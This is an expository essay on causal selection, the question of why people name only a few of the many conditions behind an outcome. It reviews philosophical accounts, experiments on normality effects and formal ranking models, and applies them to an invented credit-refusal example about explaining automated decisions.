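# Causal selection: why explanations name only a few causes, and what that means for explaining automated decisions

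## Why one cause is named when many were needed

Causal selection means picking out one or a few of the factors an outcome depended on and calling them its causes. The usual example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes a tree, the leaves on the ground are dry, the air contains oxygen, and the forest burns. If any one of these factors had been missing, there would have been no fire. People who know this still say that the lightning caused it. They treat the oxygen, and usually the dry leaves, as background conditions, which are factors the outcome depended on but that people do not name as causes.

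Almost any event could replace the fire as an example. *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, a cognitive science paper by Quillien and Lucas, describes two cars that crash at an intersection. The crash depended on both drivers crossing, on neither having been delayed earlier, and on the invention of the automobile, but people say that the driver who ran the red light caused it. The choice matters because people rely on it when they assign blame and when they decide what to change to keep the same thing from happening again.

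### The whole cause

Mill gave the classic statement of the puzzle in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843. In the chapter *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, he describes a person who eats a particular dish and dies. People would say that eating the dish caused the death, although the dish kills only in combination with a certain bodily constitution, a certain state of health that day, and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. Only the whole combination is invariably followed by death. Mill therefore concludes that the cause, "philosophically speaking", is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". The negative conditions are the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect.

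Mill also considered why people name only one condition as the cause. Some conditions are too obvious to mention. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, nobody adds that he had weight, although the fall depended on his weight as much as on the slip. People also favour events over standing states. The meal happened a moment before the illness, while the constitution had been there for years, so the meal seems closer to the death. Mill thought this closeness was an illusion, because the last condition to arrive completes the set but is no more closely related to the effect than the others. People also don't always name the last condition. When a stone thrown into water sinks, a speaker may correctly say that it sank because of the earth's attraction, or because it is heavier than an equal volume of water. Mill concluded that people choose in a "capricious manner", according to the purpose of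 the conversation. In his example of a chairman's casting vote, people call the chairman the cause of the result because they want to hold him responsible, although nobody supposes that his vote contributed more than any other vote on the winning side.

Mill's view combines the claim that the world itself does not mark out any condition as the real cause with the separate claim that people's choices follow no rule. Most philosophers have agreed with him, including David Lewis, who attributed selection to "invidious distinctions". Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, accepts that people cite only a few of the enormous number of factors that determined an event, but disputes that they choose capriciously. The cited factors do not look like a random draw in which every factor had the same odds. This observation about practice means there is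 a pattern to explain, even if all the conditions are equal as far as the world is concerned.

### Learning, judging and selecting

Quillien and Lucas distinguish selection from two other tasks that are easily confused with it. The first is learning how the world works, for instance that a spark ignites dry leaves and that a fire needs oxygen. Someone who has learned this must still judge, yes or no, whether each factor played any part in a particular fire. Oxygen did, but the colour of the trees and the day of the week did not. Selection starts from the factors that played a part and ranks some of them above others.

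Why think that ranking is a separate task at all? Quillien and Lucas imagine a rational agent that has learned a complete causal model of the fire and yet has no inkling whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. Nothing about such an agent seems incoherent. So the human intuition in favour of the lightning must come from something beyond knowledge of the mechanism. (They do not claim that the mind performs the tasks one after another, only that it helps to keep them apart.)

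In their own experiments, participants select causes by rating how far each factor caused the outcome, and the researchers compare the scores. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) takes a similar view of ordinary speech, in which "the" cause is the factor that ranks highest. However, a ranking does not determine how many factors a speaker should mention.

### But-for causes and causal models

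The simplest test for the yes-or-no judgement is the lawyers' but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015) defines this formally in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A variable X having the value x is a but-for cause of an outcome if X did have that value, the outcome did occur, and for some other value x′, the outcome would not have occurred had X been x′. Lightning, dry leaves and oxygen all pass this test, so it cannot by itself explain why people shorten the list of causes, as Mill complained they do.

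Applying the test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which a causal model can represent. A simple model has variables, a rule and probabilities. Quillien and Lucas use a game of chance in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds 1 green ball and 9 black ones, the second holds 4 blue and 6 black, and the player wins only by drawing a green ball and a blue ball. The variables are Green, Blue and Win, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The rule is that Win is 1 exactly when Green and Blue are both 1. The probabilities are 0.1 for Green and 0.4 for Blue, so a player wins 4% of the time. If a player has drawn green and blue and won, we can test whether the green ball was a but-for cause by setting Green to 0, leaving Blue at 1, and applying the rule again. Win becomes 0, so the green ball was a but-for cause. The rule runs in one direction only, so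 setting Win to 1 by hand would not change which balls were drawn.

Halpern and Hitchcock do the same for a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning (L) and a match that an arsonist drops (M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire (FF), the rule is

FF = min(L, M),

which is 1 only when L and M are both 1. If either source is enough, the rule is

FF = max(L, M).

Oxygen does not appear in either equation. Halpern and Hitchcock could have given it a variable, but they chose to write each equation for a forest where such conditions are already present. This is convenient, but it is also where the modeller first selects among causes, since a factor without a variable can never come out as a cause. As they point out, a model with no variable for unattended campfires cannot identify one as a cause.

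Suppose that lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause. If either was enough, neither is, because removing only one would still leave the forest to burn. Hardly anyone would accept that neither caused the fire. The definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced in 2001 avoids this result by testing the lightning in an imagined situation without the match. The fire depends on the lightning there, so the lightning counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the match. Halpern's later version is stricter. It lets the modeller hold other variables only at the values they actually had, so the match stays dropped, and the cause is the pair, with lightning and match each a part of it. Under both versions, the lightning and the match each remain a cause or part of one, so somebody still has to choose between them.

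### Two lenders

The same two rules can govern credit decisions, as in this invented example. The both-faults lender refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and a short credit history. The either-fault lender refuses applicants who have either or both. Of all applicants, 10% have a missed payment and 60% have a short history. The two are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, so multiplying gives the share of applicants with each combination.

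| Missed payment | Short history | Share of applicants | Both-faults lender | Either-fault lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6% | refuses | refuses |
| yes | no | 4% | accepts | refuses |
| no | yes | 54% | accepts | refuses |
| no | no | 36% | accepts | accepts |

One lender refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and a short credit history, and it turns away 6% of applicants. Another refuses anyone with either fault and turns away 64%. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both faults. Which fault caused each refusal?

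Each fact is a but-for cause at the both-faults lender, and neither is at the either-fault lender. The but-for test can't separate the two facts in either case, because each rule treats them exactly alike. If people still favour one fact, the preference must come from outside the rule. The obvious candidate in these numbers is that missed payments are rare and short histories are common, and Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which the normality of a factor shifted people's causal judgements. But the applicant may also have been able to prevent a missed payment, and people blame each other for missing payments. The example doesn't show which of these differences matters.

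Whether a cause explains an outcome also depends on what the person asking already knows. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper by Halpern and Pearl, uses two arsonists in place of the lightning and the match. Each arsonist is a cause of the fire whether one match is enough or both are needed. But given reasonable assumptions about that knowledge, each alone explains the fire only if one match is enough. Similarly, the missed payment alone explains the refusal at the either-fault lender, because it guarantees a refusal whatever else is in the file. It does not guarantee one at the both-faults lender, so an applicant who did not know that their history counted as short would be right to find the answer incomplete. The but-for test gives the opposite result, since each fact passes it at the both-faults lender and fails it at the either-fault lender.

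### A number for every input, and a reason for the applicant

Real credit models use many more than two facts. A common way to explain their decisions is feature attribution, which gives each feature (an input to the model, such as income or length of credit history) a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known versions use Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff. If a model has forty inputs, the explanation of an applicant's refusal contains forty numbers, some for inputs that counted towards refusal and some for inputs that counted against it. The method weights every condition but sets no cutoff for which ones to name.

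In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons for the refusal, so it has to select some reasons and omit others. It could easily do this by sorting the forty numbers and reporting the largest few, but that procedure has no evident connection with how people choose causes and may well pick different ones.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) did the most to bring this problem to the attention of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The survey covers more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its four main findings is that people "rarely, if ever" expect the complete cause of an event, and that they pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number. Part of the reason is that the full set of causes can be so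 large. Miller cites a diagram of a fatal car accident by the psychologist Denis Hilton, which contains over 20 events and 30 causes even though it is based on a story of only a few paragraphs.

Miller therefore distinguished causal attribution from explanation. Attribution means extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them. He argued that much of the work in explainable AI stopped there, which is often the easiest part of the problem because the causes are available inside the model. Some methods did pick out important features, but he knew of none that used psychological research on how people select causes to do so. In the year the survey first appeared, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, also scanned the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers they judged relevant, 11 cited no behavioural research on how people explain, and one derived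 its algorithm from such research. They call the scan illustrative, and a list that short is weak evidence about the field, even as it was in 2017.

The claim about one or two causes is plausible as a description of conversation, but the experiments in Miller's survey support it unevenly. In one, participants read that Cheryl had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. They were choosing between rival guesses about what happened, so the result is weak evidence about how people choose among causes they already know, which is the lenders' situation. In another experiment, participants favored the longer explanation, rating "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely explanation of his going to a restaurant than either half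 alone.

In the study closest to automated decisions, Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Users understood the system best when explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort, and they liked accurate but incomplete explanations least. Someone who has to deal with a system again, as a refused applicant may, could therefore want more than the one or two causes that would satisfy them in conversation.

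## Abnormal and easily altered events

Among the two lenders' applicants, missed payments are rarer than short credit histories, which could lead people to favour the missed payment as the cause of a refusal. Psychologists and philosophers study such differences as differences in normality, which covers both how much people expect an event and how closely it matches what should happen. Related research examines mutability, or how easily people can imagine an event having gone differently.

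### Three kinds of norm

The philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe distinguished three kinds of norm that an event can violate in 2009, as Livengood and Rose report in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*. Statistical norms concern what usually happens. A lightning strike in a forest violates one, while oxygen in the forest's air conforms to one. Prescriptive norms concern what is right or wrong, so jaywalking violates one even in a town where everybody does it. Functional norms apply to mechanisms with a job to do. A smoke detector that beeps only when there is smoke conforms to its functional norm, and a bicycle with a stuck brake violates one.

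At the two lenders, a missed payment violates a statistical norm, because only 10% of applicants have one, and a prescriptive norm, because borrowers ought to pay on time. A short history violates neither norm. If a credit bureau's software attached a stranger's unpaid bill to an applicant's file, the error would violate a functional norm.

Statistical normality also depends on the comparison group. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee discuss an old philosophical example in which scientists on Venus watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is scarce, so the Venusians would supposedly say that the oxygen caused the fire. Similarly, a short credit history is ordinary among applicants aged 20 but unusual among applicants aged 60.

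### The professor and the pens

The best-known experiment in this field separates prescriptive norms from statistical ones. Knobe and Fraser (2008) wrote a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

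Knobe and Fraser gave this story to 18 undergraduates and asked how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem. Bebb and Beebee report that, on average, the students agreed that the professor had caused it and disagreed that the assistant had. The problem depended on both of them, and both did what people in their position typically do, so neither the but-for test nor frequency can explain the difference.

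Eighteen students is a very small sample, and a professor differs from an assistant in more than what the rules permit. Phillips and colleagues later addressed the second concern by changing the rule in the story while keeping the same characters. When professors in the story were also allowed to take pens, participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. The small sample matters little now that more than a dozen later papers, listed by Bebb and Beebee, have found similar results, many of them using other stories. Bebb and Beebee call the effect one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

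When an outcome needed both of two factors, people tend to rate the less normal one as more of a cause, an effect called abnormal inflation. The effect does not require a human wrongdoer. In a story by Hitchcock and Knobe, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire belongs there, but the red wire belongs in another part of the machine. When both wires touched the battery and the machine short-circuited, participants were more willing to say the red wire caused it, although that wire had violated only a functional norm.

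The evidence on statistical norms is older but less clear. In 1986 the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions focus model. In this model, people first find the conditions that were each necessary for the event and together enough to produce it. They then compare the event with a normal case in which it did not happen, and treat the abnormal condition as the cause. Hilton later gave the example of a train that derails because of its speed, its weight and a bent rail. Trains normally have speed and weight, so an explanation that mentions only the bent rail seems complete.

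Frequency and permission can also conflict. Roxborough and Cumby rewrote the pen story so that professors, who were not allowed to take pens, always took them, while assistants, who were allowed, never did. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that participants still tended to pick the professor, although frequency alone would have favored the assistant. But Livengood and Rose note that these participants rated the professor lower than Knobe and Fraser's students had, which Roxborough and Cumby took as a sign that frequency has some influence too. This is weak evidence, because the ratings come from two separate studies with different participants.

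A third result, from Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), points the other way. They distinguished what is typical of a group from what is typical of one person. Group typicality made no difference to causal ratings, but participants rated people as more of a cause when they had acted as they usually did. So a refused applicant's missed payment might seem more of a cause if the applicant regularly missed payments, which is the reverse of abnormal inflation. Icard and colleagues nevertheless treat statistical and prescriptive norms as contributing to a single sense of normality, and leave open how people combine them. The missed payment is abnormal on both counts, so how the norms combine matters little there, but it would matter for a feature that is rare and entirely proper, such as a recent move from abroad.

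### How one factor's abnormality affects the other

When one factor violates a norm, people also change how they rate the factor that doesn't. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect, which later papers call supersession, in four experiments in *Causal superseding*. In one of their stories, Alex plays a board game in which he flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. He wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. The total had to be greater than 2 for some participants (a 35 in 36 chance) and greater than 11 for others (a 1 in 36 chance). In both versions, Alex flips heads, rolls a 12 and wins.

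Participants gave the coin less credit for the win when the dice roll was unlikely to succeed, even though the coin did the same thing and had the same even odds in both versions. The difference was statistically significant. Prescriptive norms have the same effect. In another scenario, a motion detector goes off only if two people are in a room, and Billy and Suzy both walk in. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there.

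Kominsky and colleagues reject the explanation that people have a fixed amount of causation to divide, so that whatever Billy gains Suzy must lose. They cite earlier studies in which participants judged each of several necessary causes fully responsible for an outcome. Supersession also disappears when either factor would have been enough. If Alex wins with heads or with a good roll, the odds of the roll don't affect how people rate the coin.

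At the both-faults lender, the rarity and impropriety of the missed payment should raise its own rating and lower that of the short history. An applicant with the same short history could therefore see it as a major or a minor cause of the decision, depending on what else was in the file.

### When either factor was enough

Until 2017 nearly all of this research concerned outcomes that needed both factors. Icard and colleagues then tested how people judge the abnormal factor itself when either factor alone would have been enough. They recruited 480 people online for each of two experiments. In the first, every participant read one story about Suzy, who always followed the rules, and Billy, who either followed them or broke them. The stories concerned a motion detector, a bridge that collapses, information deleted from a computer network and a car that needs starting. The outcome needed both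 people in half of the versions, and either person was enough in the other half. Participants rated how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The second experiment used new stories in which the factor being judged was statistically likely or unlikely.

| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Mean rating when the factor violated the norm | Mean rating when it conformed |
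|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

In the rows where the outcome required both factors, people rate the less normal factor as more of a cause, which is called abnormal inflation. In the rows where either factor was enough, they rate it as less of a cause, which is called abnormal deflation. All four differences were statistically significant, although deflation was the smaller effect in both experiments. The researchers excluded participants who misunderstood the story, 54 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. The larger number of exclusions in the second experiment makes the result for statistical norms somewhat less secure than the result for prescriptive norms.

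Deflation is the more surprising finding because it means that breaking a rule can make someone seem less of a cause. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply attribute outcomes to whoever deserves blame, though there were hints in the first experiment that something like blame also played a part. Inflation was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because participants were reluctant to credit a rule-breaker with it.

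Ozdemir and Walker illustrate the reversal in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* with an office kitchen that always has sugar and rarely has cream. Cooper enjoys coffee only with both. When he gets both, people tend to attribute his happiness to the cream. Diane enjoys coffee with either one. She would have been happy with the usual sugar, so when she gets both, the cream seems to add nothing, and people tend to mention the sugar.

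Icard and colleagues asked about one factor at a time, but a refused applicant wants to know which of two facts to hold responsible. Ozdemir and Walker asked 179 adults to make that kind of choice across three experiments. In the first, pairs of spinning stars powered a music box. In some versions, one star had always worked when tested and the other had worked only half the time, and both spun and the music played. In other versions, the half-reliable star was paired with one that had never worked, and neither spun and no music played. When the outcome needed both stars, 78% of adults picked the less expected event as the explanation. When either star was enough, 79% picked the more expected one. The other two experiments gave similar figures for adults, except that in one of them the preference for the abnormal event fell to 67% and was no longer clearly different from chance.

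If people judge credit files as they judge music boxes, an applicant with both faults will probably blame the missed payment when the lender rejects only files with both faults, and the short history when the lender rejects files with either fault. The file and the frequency of each fault are the same in both cases, and only the lender's rule differs.

The silent trials add a complication, because a music box that needs two working stars to play needs only one broken star to stay silent. The lenders also require both factors for one outcome and either factor for the opposite outcome. The either-fault lender refuses applicants for one fault but accepts only those with both a clean payment record and a long history. People should credit the long history for these acceptances because it is the rarer merit (40% of all applicants have one, while 90% have a clean record). At the both-faults lender,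 either merit is enough for acceptance, so people should credit the clean record, the more common merit. Across refusals and acceptances at both lenders, an explanation method that always highlights the rarer feature would get two of the four cases wrong.

### Factors that never vary

The oxygen in a forest is not only normal but also never changes from one day to the next, and Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, argued that this constancy explains why people leave it out. Their account starts from the events a question implicitly compares, which they call the focal set. Someone who asks what caused a forest fire wants to know what made the difference between this occasion and other occasions in the same forest when there was no fire. Within the focal set, people compute a contrast for each factor:

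ΔP is the share of cases with the factor that show the effect, minus the share of cases without the factor that show it.

If the contrast is noticeably above zero, the factor is a cause. Lightning is a cause because fires are more frequent with it than without it. The contrast can't be computed for oxygen because the focal set contains no occasions without it. But people know from other settings that fires need oxygen, which makes it a background condition, called an enabling condition. The stones in the forest are irrelevant because they make no difference to fires in any setting.

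Cheng and Novick objected to normality as an alternative. If a man was wearing his wedding ring as usual when his flat exploded, the ring and the oxygen in the flat were equally normal, so normality cannot explain why only the oxygen mattered. Common things can also be causes. A virus still causes a disease when the virus is widespread, and people understand that gravity makes objects fall.

They tested the point with 78 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one story, a farmer grows corn in five fields that get the same sun and water. The corn matures where the soil is rich and fails where earlier farming has depleted it. Some students were told that four of the five fields had rich soil, and others that only one did. In a second story, dandelions grew in the sunny parts of a yard but not in the shade, with the same soil and water throughout. For each story, students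 sorted the factors into causes, mere conditions and irrelevant facts.

On average, 90% of students called soil nutrients a cause in the corn story, where nutrients varied, and 7% did in the dandelion story, where nutrients were constant. For sunlight, the figures were 12% in the corn story and 93% in the dandelion story. Whether the varying factor was common or rare made no detectable difference. In the dandelion story, 95% of students called sunlight a cause when most of the area was sunny, and 91% did when most of it was in shade. It also made no difference that the farmer wanted his corn while nobody wanted the dandelions.

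These results are strong evidence against the simple rule that people name whatever is unusual, but weaker evidence against a comparative rule, that people name the least constant of the necessary factors. When four fields out of five had rich soil, all five still had sun and water, so rich soil was still the least constant. The students also sorted factors into categories, which would hide differences of a point or two on a seven-point scale. Each story contained only one necessary factor that varied, whereas the stories in which later researchers found inflation contained two.

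Both faults vary among the lenders' applicants, so each has a contrast. The both-faults lender refuses 60% of applicants with a missed payment and none without one, a contrast of 0.6. It refuses 10% of applicants with a short history and none without one, a contrast of 0.1. At the either-fault lender, the contrast is 0.4 for a missed payment (100% against 60%) and 0.9 for a short history (100% against 10%). Cheng and Novick used contrasts to decide which factors count as causes, not to rank them. Ranking by contrast would still select the missed payment at the first lender and the short history at the second. These are the choices that inflation and deflation predict, and ranking by contrast would produce them without referring to norms.

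The experiments by Icard and colleagues can distinguish between the two explanations. In the stories with two factors, a factor's contrast depends only on how common the other factor is. Making Billy's own action rarer should therefore not change his contrast, yet making a factor rarer did change how people rated it. Contrast also doesn't depend on what is permitted, but permission matters in the example of the professor with the pen. So constancy seems to explain well why people ignore oxygen, but only partly explains how they choose among the remaining factors.

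The focal set is still useful in the lender examples because it shows how the choice of comparison can determine the answer before any causes are ranked. Suppose the both-faults lender serves only students, all of whom have short histories. The missed payment is then the only candidate, because a short history doesn't distinguish the applicant from the rest of the group. An applicant who compares herself with a colleague who also missed a payment but has banked for twenty years would instead attribute the same refusal to her short history.

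Cheng and Novick also found that the listener can affect which factors people mention without affecting which ones they consider causes. In another experiment, 76 students were asked why one woman's plants grew better than her neighbours', either by the woman's mother or by a visiting alien who knew very little about plants. Students mentioned water to the alien twice as often as to the mother (66% against 32%), and sunlight five times as often (26% against 5%). In both versions, however, about 90% called water a cause and only about 20% called sunlight one, since the neighbours' gardens got just as much sunlight. A lender could thus reasonably mention a factor to someone new to credit that it would not count among the causes of the refusal.

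### Imagining it otherwise

Normality might affect causal judgement by influencing which alternatives people imagine. People judge whether something mattered partly by imagining its absence, and they imagine some alternatives more readily than others. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) contains the classic demonstration. Participants read about Mr Jones, who dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car at a crossing. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route home. In the other he had taken his usual route but left early. When participants completed the thought "if only", they tended to replace the unusual route or time with the usual one.

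Kahneman and Miller built this into a general account, norm theory, in 1986. In their account, an event brings to mind its own normal alternatives, and asking why it happened implies that it departed from them. As Cheng and Novick summarise the theory, a cause need not be rare, but it cannot be a default, the value people would have assumed anyway. In Kahneman and Miller's example, people often explain odd driving by the driver being young, elderly or female, none of which is unusual, but rarely by the driver being a middle-aged man, because that is the driver they had pictured by default. Cheng and Novick replied that people in Detroit will readily blame a car's bad design on its being made by an American company, although American cars are the default there.

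Later work extends the link between norms and imagination to prescriptive norms. Icard and colleagues cite studies in which people asked for an alternative to a story tended to mention frequent possibilities and morally better ones. People can easily imagine the professor leaving the pen on the desk, because professors ought to do that. They are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving it there, since the assistant had no particular reason to. But Icard and colleagues did not test whether their own participants were imagining anything, and say that further work would have to establish it.

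How easily people can imagine an alternative cannot fully explain which causes they select, because the alternative might have led to the same outcome. *Mental Simulation of Causality* (Wells and Gavanski, 1989) tested whether this matters. Participants read about a woman who died of an allergic reaction to wine in a dish that her boss had ordered for her. The boss had considered another dish, which also contained wine in one version of the story but not in the other. Participants judged the boss's choice to be more of a cause when the other dish would have been safe. The same events happened in both versions, which differed only in whether the obvious alternative would have prevented the death.

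This fits the both-faults lender, where each fault is a but-for cause, but fits the either-fault lender badly. Neither fault is a but-for cause in that case, so both should look weak. Yet in the first experiment by Icard and colleagues, participants rated a law-abiding Billy as more of a cause when the outcome would have happened without him (4.18) than when it would not (3.37). People evidently give a factor some credit for being enough by itself, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

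Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, challenged the link more directly. They returned to stories like that of Mr Jones and asked some participants for "if only" thoughts, some for ways to prevent the accident, and some for its causes. The "if only" thoughts resembled the ideas about prevention and focused on what Jones might have done differently, while the causes people listed centred on the other driver. People may think first of changing Jones's decision to take the coast road without considering it the cause of his death.

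The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies set different tasks. Wells and Gavanski chose the factor and asked people to rate it, while Mandel and Lehman let people choose what to write about. Imagining an alternative can help someone decide whether a given factor mattered without determining which factor they would name. A list of the easiest changes to a situation is therefore a poor substitute for a list of its causes.

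### What children choose

If the normality effects depend on imagining alternatives, people who find it hard to imagine them should not show the effects. Ozdemir and Walker gave their tasks to 96 children aged 5 to 7 as well as to the adults, with 32 children in each experiment. In the first experiment, which used the music box, 31 of 32 children chose the normal cause, whether the outcome needed both stars or only one. They may have just preferred a perfectly consistent star, so the second experiment used one star that worked three times out of four and another that worked once out of four. Thirty of the 32 children in that experiment chose the normal one.

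The third experiment replaced the music box with fans that pushed balls across a soccer field into a red ball, which then rolled towards the goal. Children could now see how each part brought about the result. When either fan was enough, 94% chose the normal cause. When both were needed, 43% chose the abnormal cause, which is no different from guessing. The children's answers depended on the structure for the first time, but they shifted only from a near-universal preference for the normal cause to no preference, and the shift rests on a few children.

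Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helped the children to simulate what would have happened otherwise. They did not measure this, and they mention that in the earlier tasks the children may simply have matched working parts with working outcomes. The result also seems at odds with an earlier study by Samland and colleagues, who told 5-year-olds a version of the pen story in which a bear is allowed to take pens and a hedgehog is not. The children chose the hedgehog as the cause, even when it did not know the rule. Children of that age can evidently favour an abnormal cause when the abnormality is breaking a rule.

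More than half of the children first answered "both", which was correct whenever the outcome needed both parts, and the experimenters had to press them to choose. Adults may therefore pick one cause partly because they have learned to, or because the question requires it.

### Which credit features people change in thought

A missed payment has almost all the features that make an event easy to undo in imagination. It happened on a particular date, was unusual, broke a rule, and had an obvious alternative, paying on time. A short credit history is harder to undo because most applicants have one, and imagining a longer one means imagining a different past several years back. Features such as income raise another difficulty because a number can differ in indefinitely many ways. An applicant who thinks "if only I earned more" has not yet specified an income to test against the lender's rule.

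In *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*, Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) studied a related difference. Their participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was under the alcohol limit for driving. Some received counterfactual explanations, which state how a different input would have changed the decision. People learned to predict the app's decisions better from explanations that mentioned categorical features, which have a few distinct values, than from those that mentioned continuous ones such as weight. Turning continuous features into categories also helped. The study supports the point about income only indirectly, because it measured understanding rather than what people spontaneously imagine, and it concerned drinking rather than credit. It does suggest that "your history is short" will be easier to follow than "your history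 is 31 months", provided the model really uses that category.

In that study, counterfactual explanations also scored higher than plain causal ones on satisfaction and trust, but they didn't help people predict the app's output any more accurately than causal ones did. This calls for caution, because an explanation built around the easiest change can feel right and still mislead. For example, suppose the lender that refuses applicants for either fault turns down someone who has both. She may well think "if only I had paid that bill", but the lender would still have refused her for the other fault.

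## Two formal models of how causes are ranked

An applicant with a missed payment and a short credit history will probably blame the missed payment if the lender rejects only people with both faults, and the short history if the lender rejects people with either one. Two formal models predict this reversal. In both, people imagine other ways the situation could have gone and use them to score each factor as a cause. The models differ in which alternatives people imagine and how those alternatives determine the score.

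### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues proposed the first model in the 2017 paper that reported their experiments on inflation and deflation. It combines two older ideas about causes, necessity and sufficiency. A factor is necessary if it passes the but-for test with everything else held as it actually was. It is sufficient to the extent that it would still have produced the outcome if other conditions had been different.

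In the model, people switch at random between checking necessity and checking sufficiency. To score the missed payment, a person would repeat these steps many times:

1. Imagine the applicant with or without a missed payment, in proportion to how normal missed payments are.
2. If the imagined applicant has no missed payment, keep the rest of the file as it was. Add a point if the lender would have accepted.
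3. If the imagined applicant has a missed payment, draw the rest of the file afresh. Add a point if the lender would refuse.

The score is the number of points divided by the number of rounds. Over many rounds it settles at

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

where P(C) is the chance of imagining the factor as present.

At the both-faults lender, each fault has a necessity of 1, because each is a but-for cause. The sufficiency of the missed payment is 0.6, since it leads to refusal only if the history is also short, and 60% of applicants have a short history. By the same reasoning, the sufficiency of the short history is 0.1. The scores are therefore

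missed payment: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

short history: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

At the either-fault lender, each fault has a necessity of 0, because neither is a but-for cause, and a sufficiency of 1. The scores become

missed payment: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

short history: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

The order reverses because people mostly imagine a rare factor as absent, so its score depends mainly on whether it was necessary. A common factor's score depends mainly on whether it is sufficient. When the outcome needs both factors, a factor's score falls as it becomes more common (abnormal inflation). When either factor is enough, the score rises as the factor becomes more common (abnormal deflation). The formula also explains why a short history seems less of a cause at the both-faults lender when missed payments are rare. A short history is then less often sufficient for a refusal.

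The calculations here use only a factor's frequency for P(C), but P(C) also depends on whether the factor breaks a rule. Missing a payment breaks a rule, so its P(C) might be lower than 0.1, which would raise its score slightly above 0.96.

The weights in the formula matter as much as necessity and sufficiency. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already combined the two using different weights. At the two lenders, his measure equals the contrast that Cheng and Novick used, so it ranks the faults in the same order as the newer formula. But it can't explain why a factor's own frequency affects its rating.

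The philosopher Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, accepts that the newer weights fit the experiments better, but wants to know why they work. Icard and colleagues say that the weights come from a simple and natural way of thinking. Someone who imagines the factor as absent asks whether the outcome would still have happened, and someone who imagines it as present asks whether it would have been enough. This describes how people might arrive at the weights, but doesn't show that these are the best weights for any purpose. (At one point Woodward's preprint says that strength increases as a factor becomes more common when both factors are needed. The formula gives the opposite result.)

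### The counterfactual effect size model

Tadeg Quillien proposed the second model in 2020 and later developed it with Christopher Lucas. In this model, people imagine many versions of the situation in which all the factors vary, and use the rule to work out the outcome in each. A factor's score is its correlation with the outcome across these versions. A correlation of 1 means the factor and the outcome always occur together, and a correlation of 0 means they are unrelated.

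For the lenders, we can calculate the correlation from the same contrasts (the difference that each fault makes to the refusal rate):

strength = contrast × (spread of the factor ÷ spread of the outcome).

The spread is the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no variable with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.30 for missed payments and 0.49 for short histories. The both-faults lender refuses 6% of applicants, so the spread of its refusals is 0.237. The either-fault lender refuses 64%, which gives a spread of 0.48. If people imagine applicants in the proportions in which they really apply, the scores at the both-faults lender are

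missed payment: 0.6 × 0.30 ÷ 0.237 = 0.76

short history: 0.1 × 0.49 ÷ 0.237 = 0.21,

and at the either-fault lender they are

missed payment: 0.4 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 0.25

short history: 0.9 × 0.49 ÷ 0.48 = 0.92.

So both models favor the missed payment at the first lender and the short history at the second. Simple correlation works here because the two faults are independent. If an applicant's age affected both, one fault could be correlated with refusal partly because of the other. In the full version of the model, people avoid this problem by imagining that they change the factor directly and averaging the effect on the outcome.

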